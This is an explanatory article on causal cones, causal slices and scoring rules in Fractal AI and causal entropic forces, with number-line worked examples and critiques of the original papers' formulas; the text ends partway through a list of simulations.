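# Causal cones and causal slices: how far ahead a model-based agent can evaluate its actions

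## What causal cones and causal slices are

A causal cone is the set of all paths that a system can take from its present state within a fixed length of time. A causal slice is the set of all states that the system can be in at one moment within that time. Both terms belong to the study of planning, in which an agent (a program or machine that chooses actions) simulates where its possible actions lead before it takes one. An agent cannot simulate forever, so it has to stop at some distance into the future, and the cone contains everything that could happen up to that point.

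The terms "causal cone" and "causal slice" come from Fractal AI, a theory of intelligent behaviour that the programmer Sergio Hernandez Cerezo and his collaborators put forward in 2018. *Solving Atari Games Using Fractals And Entropy* (Hernandez Cerezo, Duran Ballester and Baxevanakis, 2018) briefly defines both terms and applies them to a program that plays Atari video games. The underlying idea comes from physics, where *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) proposed that a system behaves adaptively when a force drives it towards states with a great variety of possible futures.

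### States, actions, models and paths

This section introduces its terms with a standard control engineering exercise, which Wissner-Gross and Freer also simulated. A cart slides along a rail, and a pole hangs from a hinge on the cart. The agent can push the cart but cannot touch the pole. By moving the cart back and forth in the right rhythm, the agent can swing the pole up and then keep it balanced upright.

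The *state* of this system is a description of it at one moment, complete enough to determine what can happen next. It consists of four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. The position and angle alone are not enough, because a pole at rest upright and a pole swinging through upright at speed look identical in a photograph but are in quite different places a tenth of a second later. An *action* is whatever the agent controls, here the force on the cart during one *tick*, a short step of simulated time of length dt.

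A *model*, or simulator, is a function that predicts the next state from the present state and an action:

x(t + dt) = f(x(t), a)

For the cart and pole, the function comes from Newton's laws. For a video game, it can be a copy of the game program. Feeding the predicted state back into the function with another action gives the state after two ticks, then three, and so on. This chain of states and actions is a *path*. A *reward* is a number that measures how desirable a state is. Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues assume that it is never negative. For the cart and pole, the height of the pole's tip above its lowest point would work.

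An agent that plans consults its model each time it chooses an action. It simulates a push, finds that the pole falls over, and simulates another. An agent can instead act from a learned habit, a fixed rule from earlier training that maps the present situation to an action without simulation. The deep Q-network, one of the game-playing systems with which Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues compare their own, works this way and estimates the value of each action directly from the screen image. A habit takes little computation to use, but it depends on what the training covered. Planning needs a model and takes computation at every decision. Planning can also involve learning, since the model itself can be learned. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents might sample future histories from learned models of their world.

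### The definitions

Let x₀ be the present state, and let τ be the *time horizon*, the length of time over which the agent simulates. The causal cone X(x₀, τ) is the set of all paths that start at x₀ and last for τ. If the pole hangs still at the start and τ is two seconds, the cone contains the path on which the cart never moves and every path on which the cart shakes the pole a little. If the motor is strong enough, the cone also contains some paths that end with the pole upright.

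The causal slice X_H(x₀, t) is the set of states that all of these paths occupy at a single time t, no later than τ. At t = 0 the slice contains only x₀. The slice at t = τ is the *final slice*, and the part of the cone before it is the *bulk*. Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues call the final slice the cone's "horizon", but they also call τ the "time horizon". "Final slice" is the safer name because "horizon" can mean either a set of states or a length of time.

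An agent only has to choose its next action, and it can reconsider everything after that. Its decision therefore depends on the paths that each action leaves open. The *conditional causal cone* X(x₀, τ|a) is the set of paths in the cone that begin with action a, and the agent compares two actions by comparing their conditional cones.

A path has to include actions as well as states so that every path in the cone falls into exactly one conditional cone. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) defines a trajectory this way, as alternating states and actions, and notes that different sequences of actions can produce the same history of states. Suppose the cart rests against a buffer at the left end of its rail. A gentle push to the left and no push both leave it where it is. If a path were only a list of states, the path on which nothing moves would belong to the conditional cones of both actions.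 Including the actions makes it two paths, one in each conditional cone.

### A piece on the number line

The cone of the cart and pole is too large to write out, but the cone of a board-game piece on the number line fits in a table. The piece starts at 0, and on each tick it must move one place left (−1) or right (+1). Its position is its whole state, because it carries no speed from one tick to the next. With a time horizon of three ticks, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths.

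| Moves | Position after 1 tick | After 2 ticks | After 3 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| −1, −1, +1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1, +1, −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1, +1, +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1, −1, −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| +1, −1, +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1, +1, −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The eight rows are the cone X(0, 3). Each column of positions, with the repeats struck out, is a slice:

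- X_H(0, 1) = {−1, 1}
- X_H(0, 2) = {−2, 0, 2}
- X_H(0, 3) = {−3, −1, 1, 3}, the final slice

After three ticks, one path ends at −3, three end at −1, three at 1 and one at 3. In general, there are 2ᵗ paths of t ticks, but the slice at time t has only t + 1 states. After ten ticks, there are 1,024 paths and 11 states. The number of paths that reach position x at time t is the number of ways to choose which (t + x)/2 of the t moves go right.

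The first move splits the cone into two conditional cones. The top four rows begin with −1 and form X(0, 3|−1); the bottom four begin with +1 and form X(0, 3|+1). No path is in both, but paths from different halves can end at the same position. Those that begin with −1 end in {−3, −1, 1}, and those that begin with +1 end in {−1, 1, 3}. Six of the eight paths end at −1 or 1, the two positions the sets share. If the piece is at −1 after three ticks, its position doesn't reveal its first move, because two of the three paths that lead there began with a step to the left and one began with a step to the right. A reward at −1 is therefore reachable after either first action, and only the number of paths that lead to it differs.

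A *dead state* is one from which the agent's actions no longer affect what happens, such as a lost game or a cart that has run off its rail. In the Atari program of Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues, the programmer sets a flag for death and can use it to forbid any region of the state space. Suppose that −2 is dead, so a piece that lands there stays there whatever the agent does. The final slice becomes {−2, −1, 1, 3}, and two of the eight paths finish stuck at −2. The conditional cones still hold four paths each, but only two of the four are alive at the end after a first step to the left, compared with all four after a first step to the right.

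### How slices join, and what they leave out

Slices compose. To find where the system can be after s + t, find first where it can be after s, then find where it can go from each of those states in a further t, and put the results together:

X_H(x₀, s + t) = the union of X_H(y, t) over all states y in X_H(x₀, s)

On the number line, with s = 2 and t = 1, the slice after two ticks is {−2, 0, 2}. One more tick leads from −2 to {−3, −1}, from 0 to {−1, 1} and from 2 to {1, 3}. The union of these sets is {−3, −1, 1, 3}, as in the table. The same argument applies to any model of the kind defined above. At time s, a path of length s + t is at some state in the s-slice, so it ends in that state's t-slice. Conversely, any path that arrives at a state can continue with any path that departs from it, because the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

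That last step fails if the description of the state leaves something out. If it recorded only the cart's position and not its velocity, the rule would join a path on which the cart arrives at the middle of the rail moving right to one on which it leaves the middle moving left, a reversal that no motor could produce. Restrictions on whole paths can also break the rule. *Planning as Goal Recognition* considers only trajectories in which no state occurs twice, which is sensible when finding a route to a goal because loops waste effort. Under that restriction, only two of the eight paths on the number line survive, the ones that go straight to −3 and straight to 3. But the loop-free paths of two ticks from −1 end at −3 and 1, and those from 1 end at −1 and 3, so the union again has four states, including −1 and 1, which no loop-free path from 0 reaches in three ticks. A causal cone includes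 paths with loops because time passes while the piece steps back and forth, and returning to an earlier state is often the best option for an agent trying to stay upright or alive.

Composition makes slices convenient because a program can carry a slice forward tick by tick and discard the paths behind it. However, a slice contains no information about how the system arrived. For example, three paths end at position 1 after three ticks: one through −1 and 0, one through 1 and 0, and one through 1 and 2. If there is a coin at 2, only the last path picks it up, but the final slice has a single entry, "1", for all three. The slice also omits the number of paths, so −3 and −1 appear once each, although three times as many paths lead to −1.

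If the coin matters, the state has to include it. If the state consists of the position and the number of coins in hand, the final slice grows from four states to five: (−3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1). The state can record anything about the past in this way, but this makes the slices larger. Whether a slice is a fair summary of a cone therefore depends on what the designer chooses to include in the state before any planning starts.

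### The real cone, the model's cone and the sampled cone

The definition refers to all the paths that "the system" can take, which could mean three different sets: the paths the real system can take, given how the world responds to each action; the paths the model predicts; and the few paths a program has computed by the time it must act. Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues use "cone" for more than one of these. They define it as the set of *all* possible paths, but a few pages later they describe a parameter that limits how many simulation steps the program may use "to build a causal cone", which can only mean the computed paths.

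The real cone and the model's cone differ wherever the model is wrong. The model's cone can include states the agent can't reach and leave out states it can. For example, a wall on the number line might keep the piece off position 2, so that a piece at 1 which tries to step right stays at 1. If the agent's model lacks the wall, the two cones still agree after one tick. After three, the model's final slice is {−3, −1, 1, 3}, while the real one is {−3, −1, 0, 1}. The model includes 3, which the piece can't reach, and omits 0, which the piece reaches with the moves +1, +1, −1 because the wall keeps it at 1 on the second move. A planner that relies on this model may work toward a reward at 3 and never consider one at 0.

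The computed paths are a sample from the model's cone. In Fractal AI, a set of *walkers* produces them. Each walker is a simulated copy of the system that starts at x₀ and traces a single path, and the *scanning policy* is the rule by which the walkers choose their actions. Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues write that the number of walkers determines "how thick" the resulting picture of the cone is. Eight walkers moving at random on the number line will usually miss some of its eight paths. On average they find a little over five different ones, and the chance that none of them reaches 3 is (7/8)⁸, about 34 per cent. A state's absence from the sample is therefore weak evidence that the system cannot reach it, and the evidence grows weaker as τ grows and the paths multiply.

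*Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) combines these ideas in a method for robots. A robot's control policy proposes several candidate action sequences, and a learned world model predicts the future that would follow from each. The predictions start from the same observation and use the same random draws, and they differ only in the proposed actions, so they are a small sample of the model's cone. (The states in it are internal codes that the model computes from the robot's observations, not positions in metres.) The robot carries out its chosen sequence until the moment when the predicted futures start to diverge faster than before, then plans again. This is a sensible use of a sampled cone, but the predictions can agree and still be wrong. If the model hasn't learned how slippery cups behave, all of its predictions can show a cup staying in the gripper when it would actually slip.

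In the Atari experiments, there is no gap between the model's cone and the real one because the walkers act in copies of the game itself. Any shortfall therefore comes from sampling. Such experiments can show how well a program samples a cone, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong, as it usually is for an agent outside a game.

### Reachable sets and reachable tubes

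In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, a causal slice is called the *forward reachable set* at time t, the set of states a system can be in at that time after a given start. *PAAMP* (2024), a method for planning robot motion, defines a map that takes each trajectory in a set to its state at time t. Applying such a map to every path in a cone gives the slice at t. Several paths can lead to the same state, so the slice loses information about which path was taken.

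A *forward reachable tube* is the set of states that the system can visit at any time during an interval. Because it contains states rather than paths, it holds less information than a cone. For the piece on the number line, the tube over the first three ticks is every whole number from −3 to 3, which doesn't show that the piece can never be at 2 after exactly three ticks. *Learning Plannable Representations with Causal InfoGAN* (2018) uses a similarly loose definition, calling two observations "h-reachable" if some sequence of actions leads from one to the other in h steps *or fewer*. Arriving early does no harm there, since the purpose is to break a long route into waypoints that a simple controller can connect. When timing matters, a plan can fail because a state is reachable within three ticks but not at exactly three.

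*Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023) applies the composition rule to traffic. It computes where another agent might go over successive short intervals, using the reachable set at the end of each interval as the starting set for the next. A planner then treats the other agent's tube as an obstacle that grows with time. Because each set has a time, the planner can send its own vehicle through ground the other agent might eventually occupy, as long as the vehicle leaves before the other agent could get there. A single set for the whole period would rule out that ground from the start.

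As with reachable sets, a state in a causal slice is one the system *can* be in, not necessarily one the agent can bring about. If the agent controls the piece on the number line, it can make sure the piece ends at 3. If a coin toss decides each move instead, the cone still contains the same eight paths and the slice the same four states, but the agent has no control over where the piece ends.

The other caution is that noise can make a slice uninformative if it is treated only as a set. In the simulations of Wissner-Gross and Freer, a random force with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution kicks the moving parts at short regular intervals. A Gaussian distribution gives some probability, however tiny, to a kick of any size, so every position in the permitted region is possible after a single interval. The set of reachable states therefore fills the whole region almost at once, and only the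 probabilities of the various paths distinguish one state from another. Wissner-Gross and Freer build their theory on those probabilities, and *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* works with probabilistic reachable sets. The set-based definitions of Fractal AI need a similar addition, either a probability for each path or a reward for each state, to be useful in a noisy world.

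### Where the terms come from

In relativity, the future light cone of an event contains every point in space and time that a signal from the event could reach without travelling faster than light. The event cannot affect anything outside it. In the number line example, the piece moves at most one place per tick, so at time t it is at most t places from its start, and a drawing with time as the vertical axis shows a similar wedge that opens upward. The analogy between causal cones and light cones is loose. The speed of light is the same limit for everything, while the edge of a causal cone depends on the particular system and on what the agent can do to it. A light cone is also a set of points, so it is more like a stack of causal slices than a causal cone, which is a set of paths. A causal cone also need not keep widening. Suppose a marble lies at the bottom of a bowl, and the agent can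 flick it once, at the first tick, in any direction. The slices grow from the single starting state as the marble climbs the side, then shrink as friction brings it back to the bottom on every path.

Wissner-Gross and Freer mention relativity only briefly, when citing work in cosmology on the production of entropy (roughly, disorder) in "causally connected space-time regions". In ordinary statistical physics, a microstate is one exact arrangement of a system, and a macrostate is a group of microstates that share some overall property. Wissner-Gross and Freer treat a whole path of duration τ as a microstate, and they use the term *causal macrostate* for all the paths that start from the same present state. Fractal AI later named this group of paths a causal cone. Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues reprint the 2013 drawing of these paths with a new caption that calls it a causal cone, and they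 add the division into slices.

The two papers also differ in why the paths diverge. In the 2013 paper, they diverge because the surroundings disturb the system at random. Wissner-Gross and Freer note that their force vanishes if the system and its environment are deterministic, since only one path then leads out of each state. In Fractal AI, the paths diverge because the walkers try different actions, so even a fully deterministic game has a wide cone.

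In both papers, "causal" means only that the present state comes first and the paths follow from it. Wissner-Gross and Freer use the word to distinguish their path entropy from an older measure, which could also group paths by properties spread over time, such as an average along the whole path. This use of "causal" is unrelated to computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which arrows between variables represent which of them would change if someone intervened on another. A cone contains no such arrows. A path on which the pole falls after a push to the left doesn't show whether the push made it fall; finding out requires looking at what the pole does when the push is different.

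*Causal Entropic Forces* appeared in *Physical Review Letters*, a peer-reviewed journal, but the work on Fractal AI has no comparable endorsement. Its authors posted the full theory on arXiv, a server that does not require peer review. A library catalogue lists *Solving Atari Games Using Fractals And Entropy* as a working paper "submitted to NIPS-2018" (a leading machine learning conference, now called NeurIPS), with no mention of acceptance. This hardly matters for the definitions, which anyone can check with a pencil and a number line, but it does matter for the game scores, which come from experiments that the authors ran and reported themselves.

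## Scoring actions by the rewards found on the slices

An agent needs a score for each action before it can choose between the conditional cones. Fractal AI produces these scores in two stages. The scanning policy spreads simulated paths through the cone, ideally with more of them where the reward is higher, and the deciding policy turns that spread into a score for each first action. *Fractal AI* (Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester, 2018) defines perfect performance at each stage and proposes a measure of how far an agent falls short of it.

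### Rewards that multiply

The reward function must be positive in every state where the agent is alive, zero in every dead state, and higher in better states. The charge of a robot's battery is a natural example, since a robot with a flat battery is in a dead state. When an agent has several goals, Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester multiply their rewards together:

R(x) = R₀(x) × R₁(x) × … × Rₙ(x)

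The factor R₀ is 1 in alive states and 0 in dead ones, so a robot with no health left gets zero reward even if its battery is full. If the designer added the two rewards instead, the robot would still get some reward for its battery.

Many useful rewards break these rules. A bank balance, for example, can be negative. The theory therefore includes a reshaping step, which subtracts the average reward of the current walkers from each reward and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards (a measure of spread). If the result, z, is zero or less, the new reward is eᶻ; if z is positive, it is 1 + ln(1 + z). The new reward is always positive, and adding 100 to every original reward doesn't change it. But a dead state's zero also becomes positive, so the programmer has to multiply by R₀ afterwards. Hernandez Cerezo and colleagues print the second case as 1 + ln(z), but that is negative for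 any z between 0 and about 0.37.

### Matching the scan to the reward

On each slice, the theory turns rewards into a *reward density* by dividing the reward of each state by the total for the slice:

P_R(x|x₀, t) = R(x) / R_TOT(x₀, t)

The *scanning density*, P_s(x|x₀, t, π_s), is the probability that a simulated path following the scanning policy π_s is at state x at time t. Suppose the piece on the number line earns a reward of 5 at position 3 and 1 everywhere else. The rewards on the final slice then total 8. A random scan, which steps left or right with equal probability, reaches each position with a probability proportional to the number of paths that lead there.

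| Position after 3 ticks | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Reward density | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 |
| Scanning density (random) | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester call a scan "intelligent" when the two densities are equal on every slice from 0 to τ. To measure the mismatch, they start from the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution, Q, stands in for another, P:

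D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows when Q gives little probability to something that P makes likely. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The divergence of the reward density from the random scan on the final slice is

⅛ log₂ 1 + ⅛ log₂ ⅓ + ⅛ log₂ ⅓ + ⅝ log₂ 5 ≈ 1.055 bits

Position 3, which has five-eighths of the reward but one-eighth of the paths, contributes about 1.451 bits. Positions −1 and 1 have a larger share of the paths than of the reward, so their terms are negative and bring the total down to 1.055 bits.

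The *scan sub-optimality* of a policy is its divergence integrated from 0 to τ, divided by the same integral for the random policy. The random policy therefore scores 1, and a perfect scan scores 0. On the number line, time moves in ticks, so the integral becomes a sum. The table below compares the random policy with one that steps right three times out of four.

| Scanning policy | Divergence at t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | Sum | Scan sub-optimality |
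|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0.082 | 1.055 | 1.137 | 1 |
| Right with probability ¾ | 0.208 | 0.497 | 0.489 | 1.193 | 1.05 |

The second policy reaches the large reward on 42 per cent of its paths, compared with 12.5 per cent for the random policy, yet it scores slightly worse than random on this measure. The rewards on the first two slices are all equal, so the measure lowers the policy's score for favouring moves to the right before the large reward appears, even though a piece cannot reach position 3 without those earlier moves.

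### The "intelligent decision" and policy IQ

After the scan, the theory scores each action by the *entropy* of its scanning density on the final slice. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how evenly a distribution is spread. It is zero if one outcome is certain and log₂ n bits if n outcomes are equally likely. The "intelligent decision" gives each action a probability proportional to this entropy:

ID(a|π_s, τ) ∝ H(P_s(x|x₀, τ, π_s, a))

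When the agent chooses from a short list of actions, it takes the one with the highest value. When the actions are continuous, such as the force on a joystick, it takes their weighted average.

The *decision sub-optimality* is the divergence between the intelligent decision and the agent's actual probabilities of choosing each action, again divided by the divergence for random choice. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester average the scanning and decision figures and call the reciprocal the policy's "IQ". They suggest using a moving average of this IQ to measure intelligence in real time.

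The name "IQ" overstates what the number measures. The intelligent decision is defined by the agent's own scan, so an agent isn't penalised for deciding from a poor scan. An agent that scans at random and then follows its own entropy scores exactly has a sub-optimality of (1 + 0)/2, and hence an IQ of 2, however little reward it collects. The IQ can also be undefined. After a random scan of the number line, both first moves have an entropy of 1.5 bits, so the intelligent decision gives each move equal probability. Random choice then has a divergence of zero from the intelligent decision, and calculating the decision figure requires dividing by that zero.

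### When no scan can match every slice

A policy that matches the reward on every slice may not exist. Suppose the reward is 8 at position 2 and 1 everywhere else. After two ticks the slice is {−2, 0, 2}, with rewards 1, 1 and 8, so a perfect scan has 80 per cent of its density at position 2. After one tick the slice is {−1, 1}, with equal rewards, so a perfect scan has half its density at each position. Only paths at position 1 can reach position 2 on the next tick, so a scan that is perfect after one tick can have at most 50 per cent of its density at position 2 after two ticks, which is less than the 80 per cent needed.

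The best compromise is to step right 65 per cent of the time on the first tick, then always step right from 1 and step either way with equal probability from −1. This gives a total divergence of 0.146 bits, compared with 0.978 for the random scan, so the policy's sub-optimality is about 0.15. No policy can do better on this cone, so zero is the wrong standard for it. In general, a perfect scan requires that no group of states holds a larger share of its slice's reward than the states one tick earlier that lead to it. Sudden large rewards, such as a goal in a game, easily break this condition.

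If the scanning policy depends only on the state, as Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester define it, the scan cannot match even a flat reward on every tick. With a reward of 1 everywhere, a matching scan spreads evenly over two positions, then three, then four, then five. To produce this spread, a piece at −1 must step left with probability 2/3 on the second tick but 3/5 on the fourth, so the policy must depend on time as well as position. This is easy to allow, and the Atari paper's looser definition, which describes the scan as a random process for a whole swarm, already does.

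A related method in machine learning avoids the conflict between slices by matching the reward only at the end. A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward. *GFlowState* (2026), which presents a tool for visualising how these networks train, describes the method as a flow through a network of states, where the flow into each intermediate state equals the flow out. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) explains that the flow must also equal the reward where an object is complete. The flow through an intermediate state does not have to match any reward there.

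Suppose that positions −2, 0 and 2 on the number line receive flows of 1, 1 and 8 after two ticks, and that the flow into position 0 comes equally from its two predecessors. Then 8.5 of the 10 units pass through position 1 and 1.5 through −1. The policy therefore steps right with probability 0.85 on the first tick, and from position 1 it steps right again with probability 8/8.5, so 80 per cent of paths end at position 2. *SkillFlow* (2026), which applies the method to choosing skills for AI agents, gives the general result: if the flow matches the reward, each end state x is reached with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the total reward over all end states. The theorem assumes that every reward is positive. An end state with zero reward gets no flow, which is the intended result for dead states in Fractal AI. *SkillFlow* still needs paths to such states, so it has to smooth their rewards.

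### A divergence that stays infinite, and one that turns negative

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if the scan gives zero probability to a state with some reward. A scan that always steps right ends at position 3 every time. The other three positions still hold three-eighths of the reward, so the divergence on the final slice is infinite. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester notice the problem and propose a different formula, which they say is well defined for any pair of distributions:

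D_H(P‖Q) = log(Π pᵢ^pᵢ / Π qᵢ^pᵢ)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so this equals Σ pᵢ log pᵢ − Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which is another way to write the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When some qᵢ is zero and the matching pᵢ is not, the denominator is zero and the result is infinite, as before. *Fractal AI Book #1*, a later edition of the theory, keeps both the formula and the claim. Zeros are common when a program estimates the scanning density by counting a few walkers. Eight random walkers leave at least one of the four final positions empty about 62 per cent of the time.

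The Atari paper of July 2018 has a different formula under the same name:

D_H(P‖Q) = log(Π (2 − pᵢ^pᵢ) / Π (2 − qᵢ^pᵢ))

Every factor now lies between 1 and 2, so the result is always finite, but it no longer measures distance. With a reward density of (0.9, 0.1) and natural logarithms, an exact match scores 0, a near match of (0.92, 0.08) scores about +0.002, and an even split of (0.5, 0.5) scores about −0.172. An agent trying to minimise this quantity would therefore prefer the even split to the exact match. The lowest possible score, about −0.42, goes to a scan that puts everything on either one of the two states.

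The new formula comes from an entropy measure, Π(2 − pᵢ^pᵢ), in a paper that Hernández Cerezo co-wrote. Amigó, Balogh and Hernández (2018), in *A Brief Review of Generalized Entropies*, show that this measure satisfies three standard conditions for a generalised entropy: it varies continuously, it is largest when all outcomes are equally likely, and adding an impossible outcome doesn't change it. All three conditions concern a single distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two distributions, and it is never negative because Σ pᵢ log qᵢ is largest when q equals p. The new formula has no equivalent property, as the even split shows.

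The Jensen–Shannon divergence was already available and would be a sound replacement. It compares each distribution with the average of the two and takes the mean of the results, which always lies between 0 and 1 bit. On the final slice with the reward of 5, it gives 0.226 bits for the random scan and 0.219 for the scan that always steps right. Using it would fix the arithmetic of scan sub-optimality, but in some cases there would still be no perfect scan.

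### Entropies that do not add

Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester turn entropies into probabilities by dividing each action's entropy by the entropy of the whole final slice. This works only if the actions' entropies add up to that total. They say this condition holds because the conditional cones partition the cone.

The number line is a counterexample. After a random scan, the paths that begin with a step left end at −3, −1 and 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, an entropy of 1.5 bits. The paths that begin with a step right also have an entropy of 1.5 bits. The whole slice, with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, has an entropy of 1.811 bits, less than the two actions' total of 3 bits. Dividing each action's entropy by the slice's entropy gives each a "probability" of 0.83, and the two add up to 1.66.

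Two separate errors cause this. As Amigó and Hernández's review correctly states, the entropy of grouped outcomes is the entropy of which group an outcome falls in plus the weighted average of the entropies within the groups. Here that gives 1 + ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 1.5 = 2.5 bits, which is the joint entropy of the first move and the final position. But the slice contains only the position, and paths from both halves of the cone can meet at −1 and 1. The final position therefore leaves an average of 0.689 bits of uncertainty about the first move. Subtracting this from 2.5 gives the slice's entropy, 1.811 bits.

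The later edition repeats the faulty sum. Dividing each entropy by the sum of the actions' entropies would give proper probabilities without changing which action scores highest, so the error matters little when the agent picks from a short list.

A more serious problem is that the score, an entropy, measures how evenly reward is spread over an action's futures, so the more a single state stands out, the lower the action scores. Suppose the reward is again 5 at position 3 and 1 elsewhere, and that the scan within each conditional cone matches the reward on its final slice. After a step left, the final positions have rewards 1, 1 and 1, so the density is even and the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. After a step right, the rewards are 1, 1 and 5, the density is 1/7, 1/7 and 5/7, and the entropy is 1.149 bits. The "intelligent decision" is therefore to step left, away from the only large reward.

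### Expected summed reward

The standard score in reinforcement learning, the field that studies how agents learn from reward, adds up rewards along each path and averages over the paths that begin with the action:

Score(a) = expected value of R(x₁) + R(x₂) + … + R(x_τ), given first action a

The average depends on what the agent does after its first move. A simple program may assume random moves, while a planner usually assumes the best moves it can find. With the reward of 5 at position 3, the rules compare as follows.

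| Rule | Left first | Right first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, random scan | 1.5 bits | 1.5 bits | Tie |
| Entropy, scan matched to reward | 1.585 bits | 1.149 bits | Left |
| Expected sum, random later moves | 3 | 4 | Right |
| Sum, best later moves | 3 | 7 | Right |

The sum also includes rewards that the agent collects on the way. If the reward of 8 is at position 2 and τ is three ticks, every position on the final slice has a reward of 1. A score based on that slice alone cannot distinguish the two first moves. The expected sum with random later moves is 6.5 for a step right and 3 for a step left, because half the paths that begin with a step right pass through position 2 on the second tick. (How such comparisons change with τ is a separate matter.)

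Sums also need no reshaping. Adding 100 to every reward adds 300 to each action's sum over three ticks, which does not change the choice. Without reshaping, the same change would cut the reward density at position 3 from 62.5 per cent to about 26 per cent, because the rewards would become 101, 101, 101 and 105.

Expected sums also have a weakness when the agent can die. If death scores zero, a gamble that either yields a reward of 3 or kills the agent, with equal probability, has an expected reward of 1.5, which beats a safe reward of 1. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester want an agent to avoid dead states however large the reward for risking them. Scoring death as zero does not guarantee this when rewards are summed, so a designer who shares their aim has to add a heavy penalty or a prohibition.

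### Searching in proportion and choosing in proportion

*Fractal AI Book #1* justifies matching the scan to the reward by analogy with gold mining, where it says miners should spread over a landscape in proportion to the probability of finding gold in each place. This is not the fastest way to find gold. Suppose the gold is in a northern valley with probability 0.8 and in a southern valley with probability 0.2. Each day a miner with no memory picks a valley at random, and he finds the gold if he picks the right one. If he goes north 80 per cent of the time, he needs two days on average (0.8 × 1/0.8 + 0.2 × 1/0.2), the same as if he tossed a fair coin. Going north two-thirds of the time takes 1.8 days, and a miner who remembers where he has dug can go north first and then south, which takes 1.2.

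Proportional spreading makes more sense if the miners in each valley divide its gold equally, because everyone then has the same income and nobody gains by moving. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester use this idea of "reward per capita" in their algorithm, where walkers in crowded, poor regions copy the states of walkers elsewhere. However, simulated walkers do not use up the reward. Ten walkers at the same state all record the same value, and the tenth adds no information if the model is deterministic and the walkers then make the same moves.

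The better argument for proportional search is that it keeps exploring several possibilities. *GFlowState* illustrates this with an agent moving on a square where the high rewards lie near the corners. A search that only moves towards higher reward may settle in one corner, while a proportional sampler visits all of them. This is useful when the reward is a rough estimate, or when a state that looks poor on an early slice leads to an excellent one later.

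Those are reasons to search widely, but they don't justify choosing actions in the same proportions. In their first sketch of the program, Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester simulate random paths and take the first action of the path with the best final reward. They then replace this rule with one based on the share of walkers that carry each first action when the scan ends. If the scan matches the reward, an action's share is the total reward of the final states its walkers occupy, divided by the total for the slice.

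Suppose action A lets the agent reach any one of 20 states, each with a reward of 1, and action B leads to a single state with a reward of 10. A has two-thirds of the total reward, so it gets two-thirds of the walkers, even though each of its states has a lower reward than B's. The entropy score gives A an even larger advantage, with 4.32 bits against 0. Best final reward and expected reward are both higher for B.

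The risk that the model is wrong should enter the calculation as a probability. This risk could make A the safer choice, because an error could close off B's only good future but is unlikely to close off all 20 of A's. If B works with probability q and otherwise ends in death, its expected reward is 10q, which is higher than A's when q is above 10 per cent. Counting walkers favours A until B's reward exceeds 20, whatever the value of q.

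The number 20 also depends partly on how the designer describes the states. If the description also recorded whether a distant lamp was on or off, and only action A left both possible, A would have 40 final states and four-fifths of the walkers, but the expected reward of each action would not change. Continuous states cause the same problem, because the total reward of a slice depends on the units of the integral. For the cart and pole, equal steps in the pole's angle are not equal steps in the height of its tip, so the two descriptions give different reward densities for the same set of futures.

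## Scoring actions by how many futures they keep open

A reward function takes work to design, and a careless one makes the agent pursue the wrong goal. Causal entropic forces need no reward function, because they push an agent towards states with a greater variety of possible futures. A related measure, empowerment, counts only the futures that the agent can bring about through its own actions.

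### Path entropy and its force

A stretched rubber band pulls back mostly because there are far more ways for its long molecules to be crumpled than straight, and random thermal motion moves them towards the more numerous arrangements. Physicists call such a pull an *entropic force*, and it equals the temperature multiplied by the slope of the entropy.

Wissner-Gross and Freer keep this formula but replace momentary arrangements with whole paths. Their *causal path entropy* is

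S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(path|x₀) ln Pr(path|x₀)

where the integral runs over all paths of length τ that start at the present state x₀. X is the group of paths with that start, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into physical units. The number-line examples below leave k_B out and use bits, as before. The *causal entropic force* is

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ)

The gradient, ∇, points in the direction where the path entropy rises fastest. The "causal path temperature", T_c, sets the strength of the force. T_c and τ are the only free parameters.

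Apart from the deterministic case, the force vanishes in two limits. If the system behaves the same way everywhere, no position has more futures than another, so the entropy has no slope. As τ shrinks to zero, the paths have no time to diverge.

For a mechanical system that receives small random kicks, Wissner-Gross and Freer rewrite the gradient as an average that we can estimate by simulation. Each path contributes its first kick, weighted by −Pr ln Pr, where Pr is the probability of the whole path. If kicks to the right lead to a greater variety of paths than kicks to the left, the rightward kicks get more total weight and the force points right.

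### The four simulations

Wissner-Gross and Freer applied the force to four simulated systems:

- **A particle in a box.** The force pushed the particle to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. Without the force, a diffusing particle's average position would also drift to the centre, but its most likely position would stay where it started.
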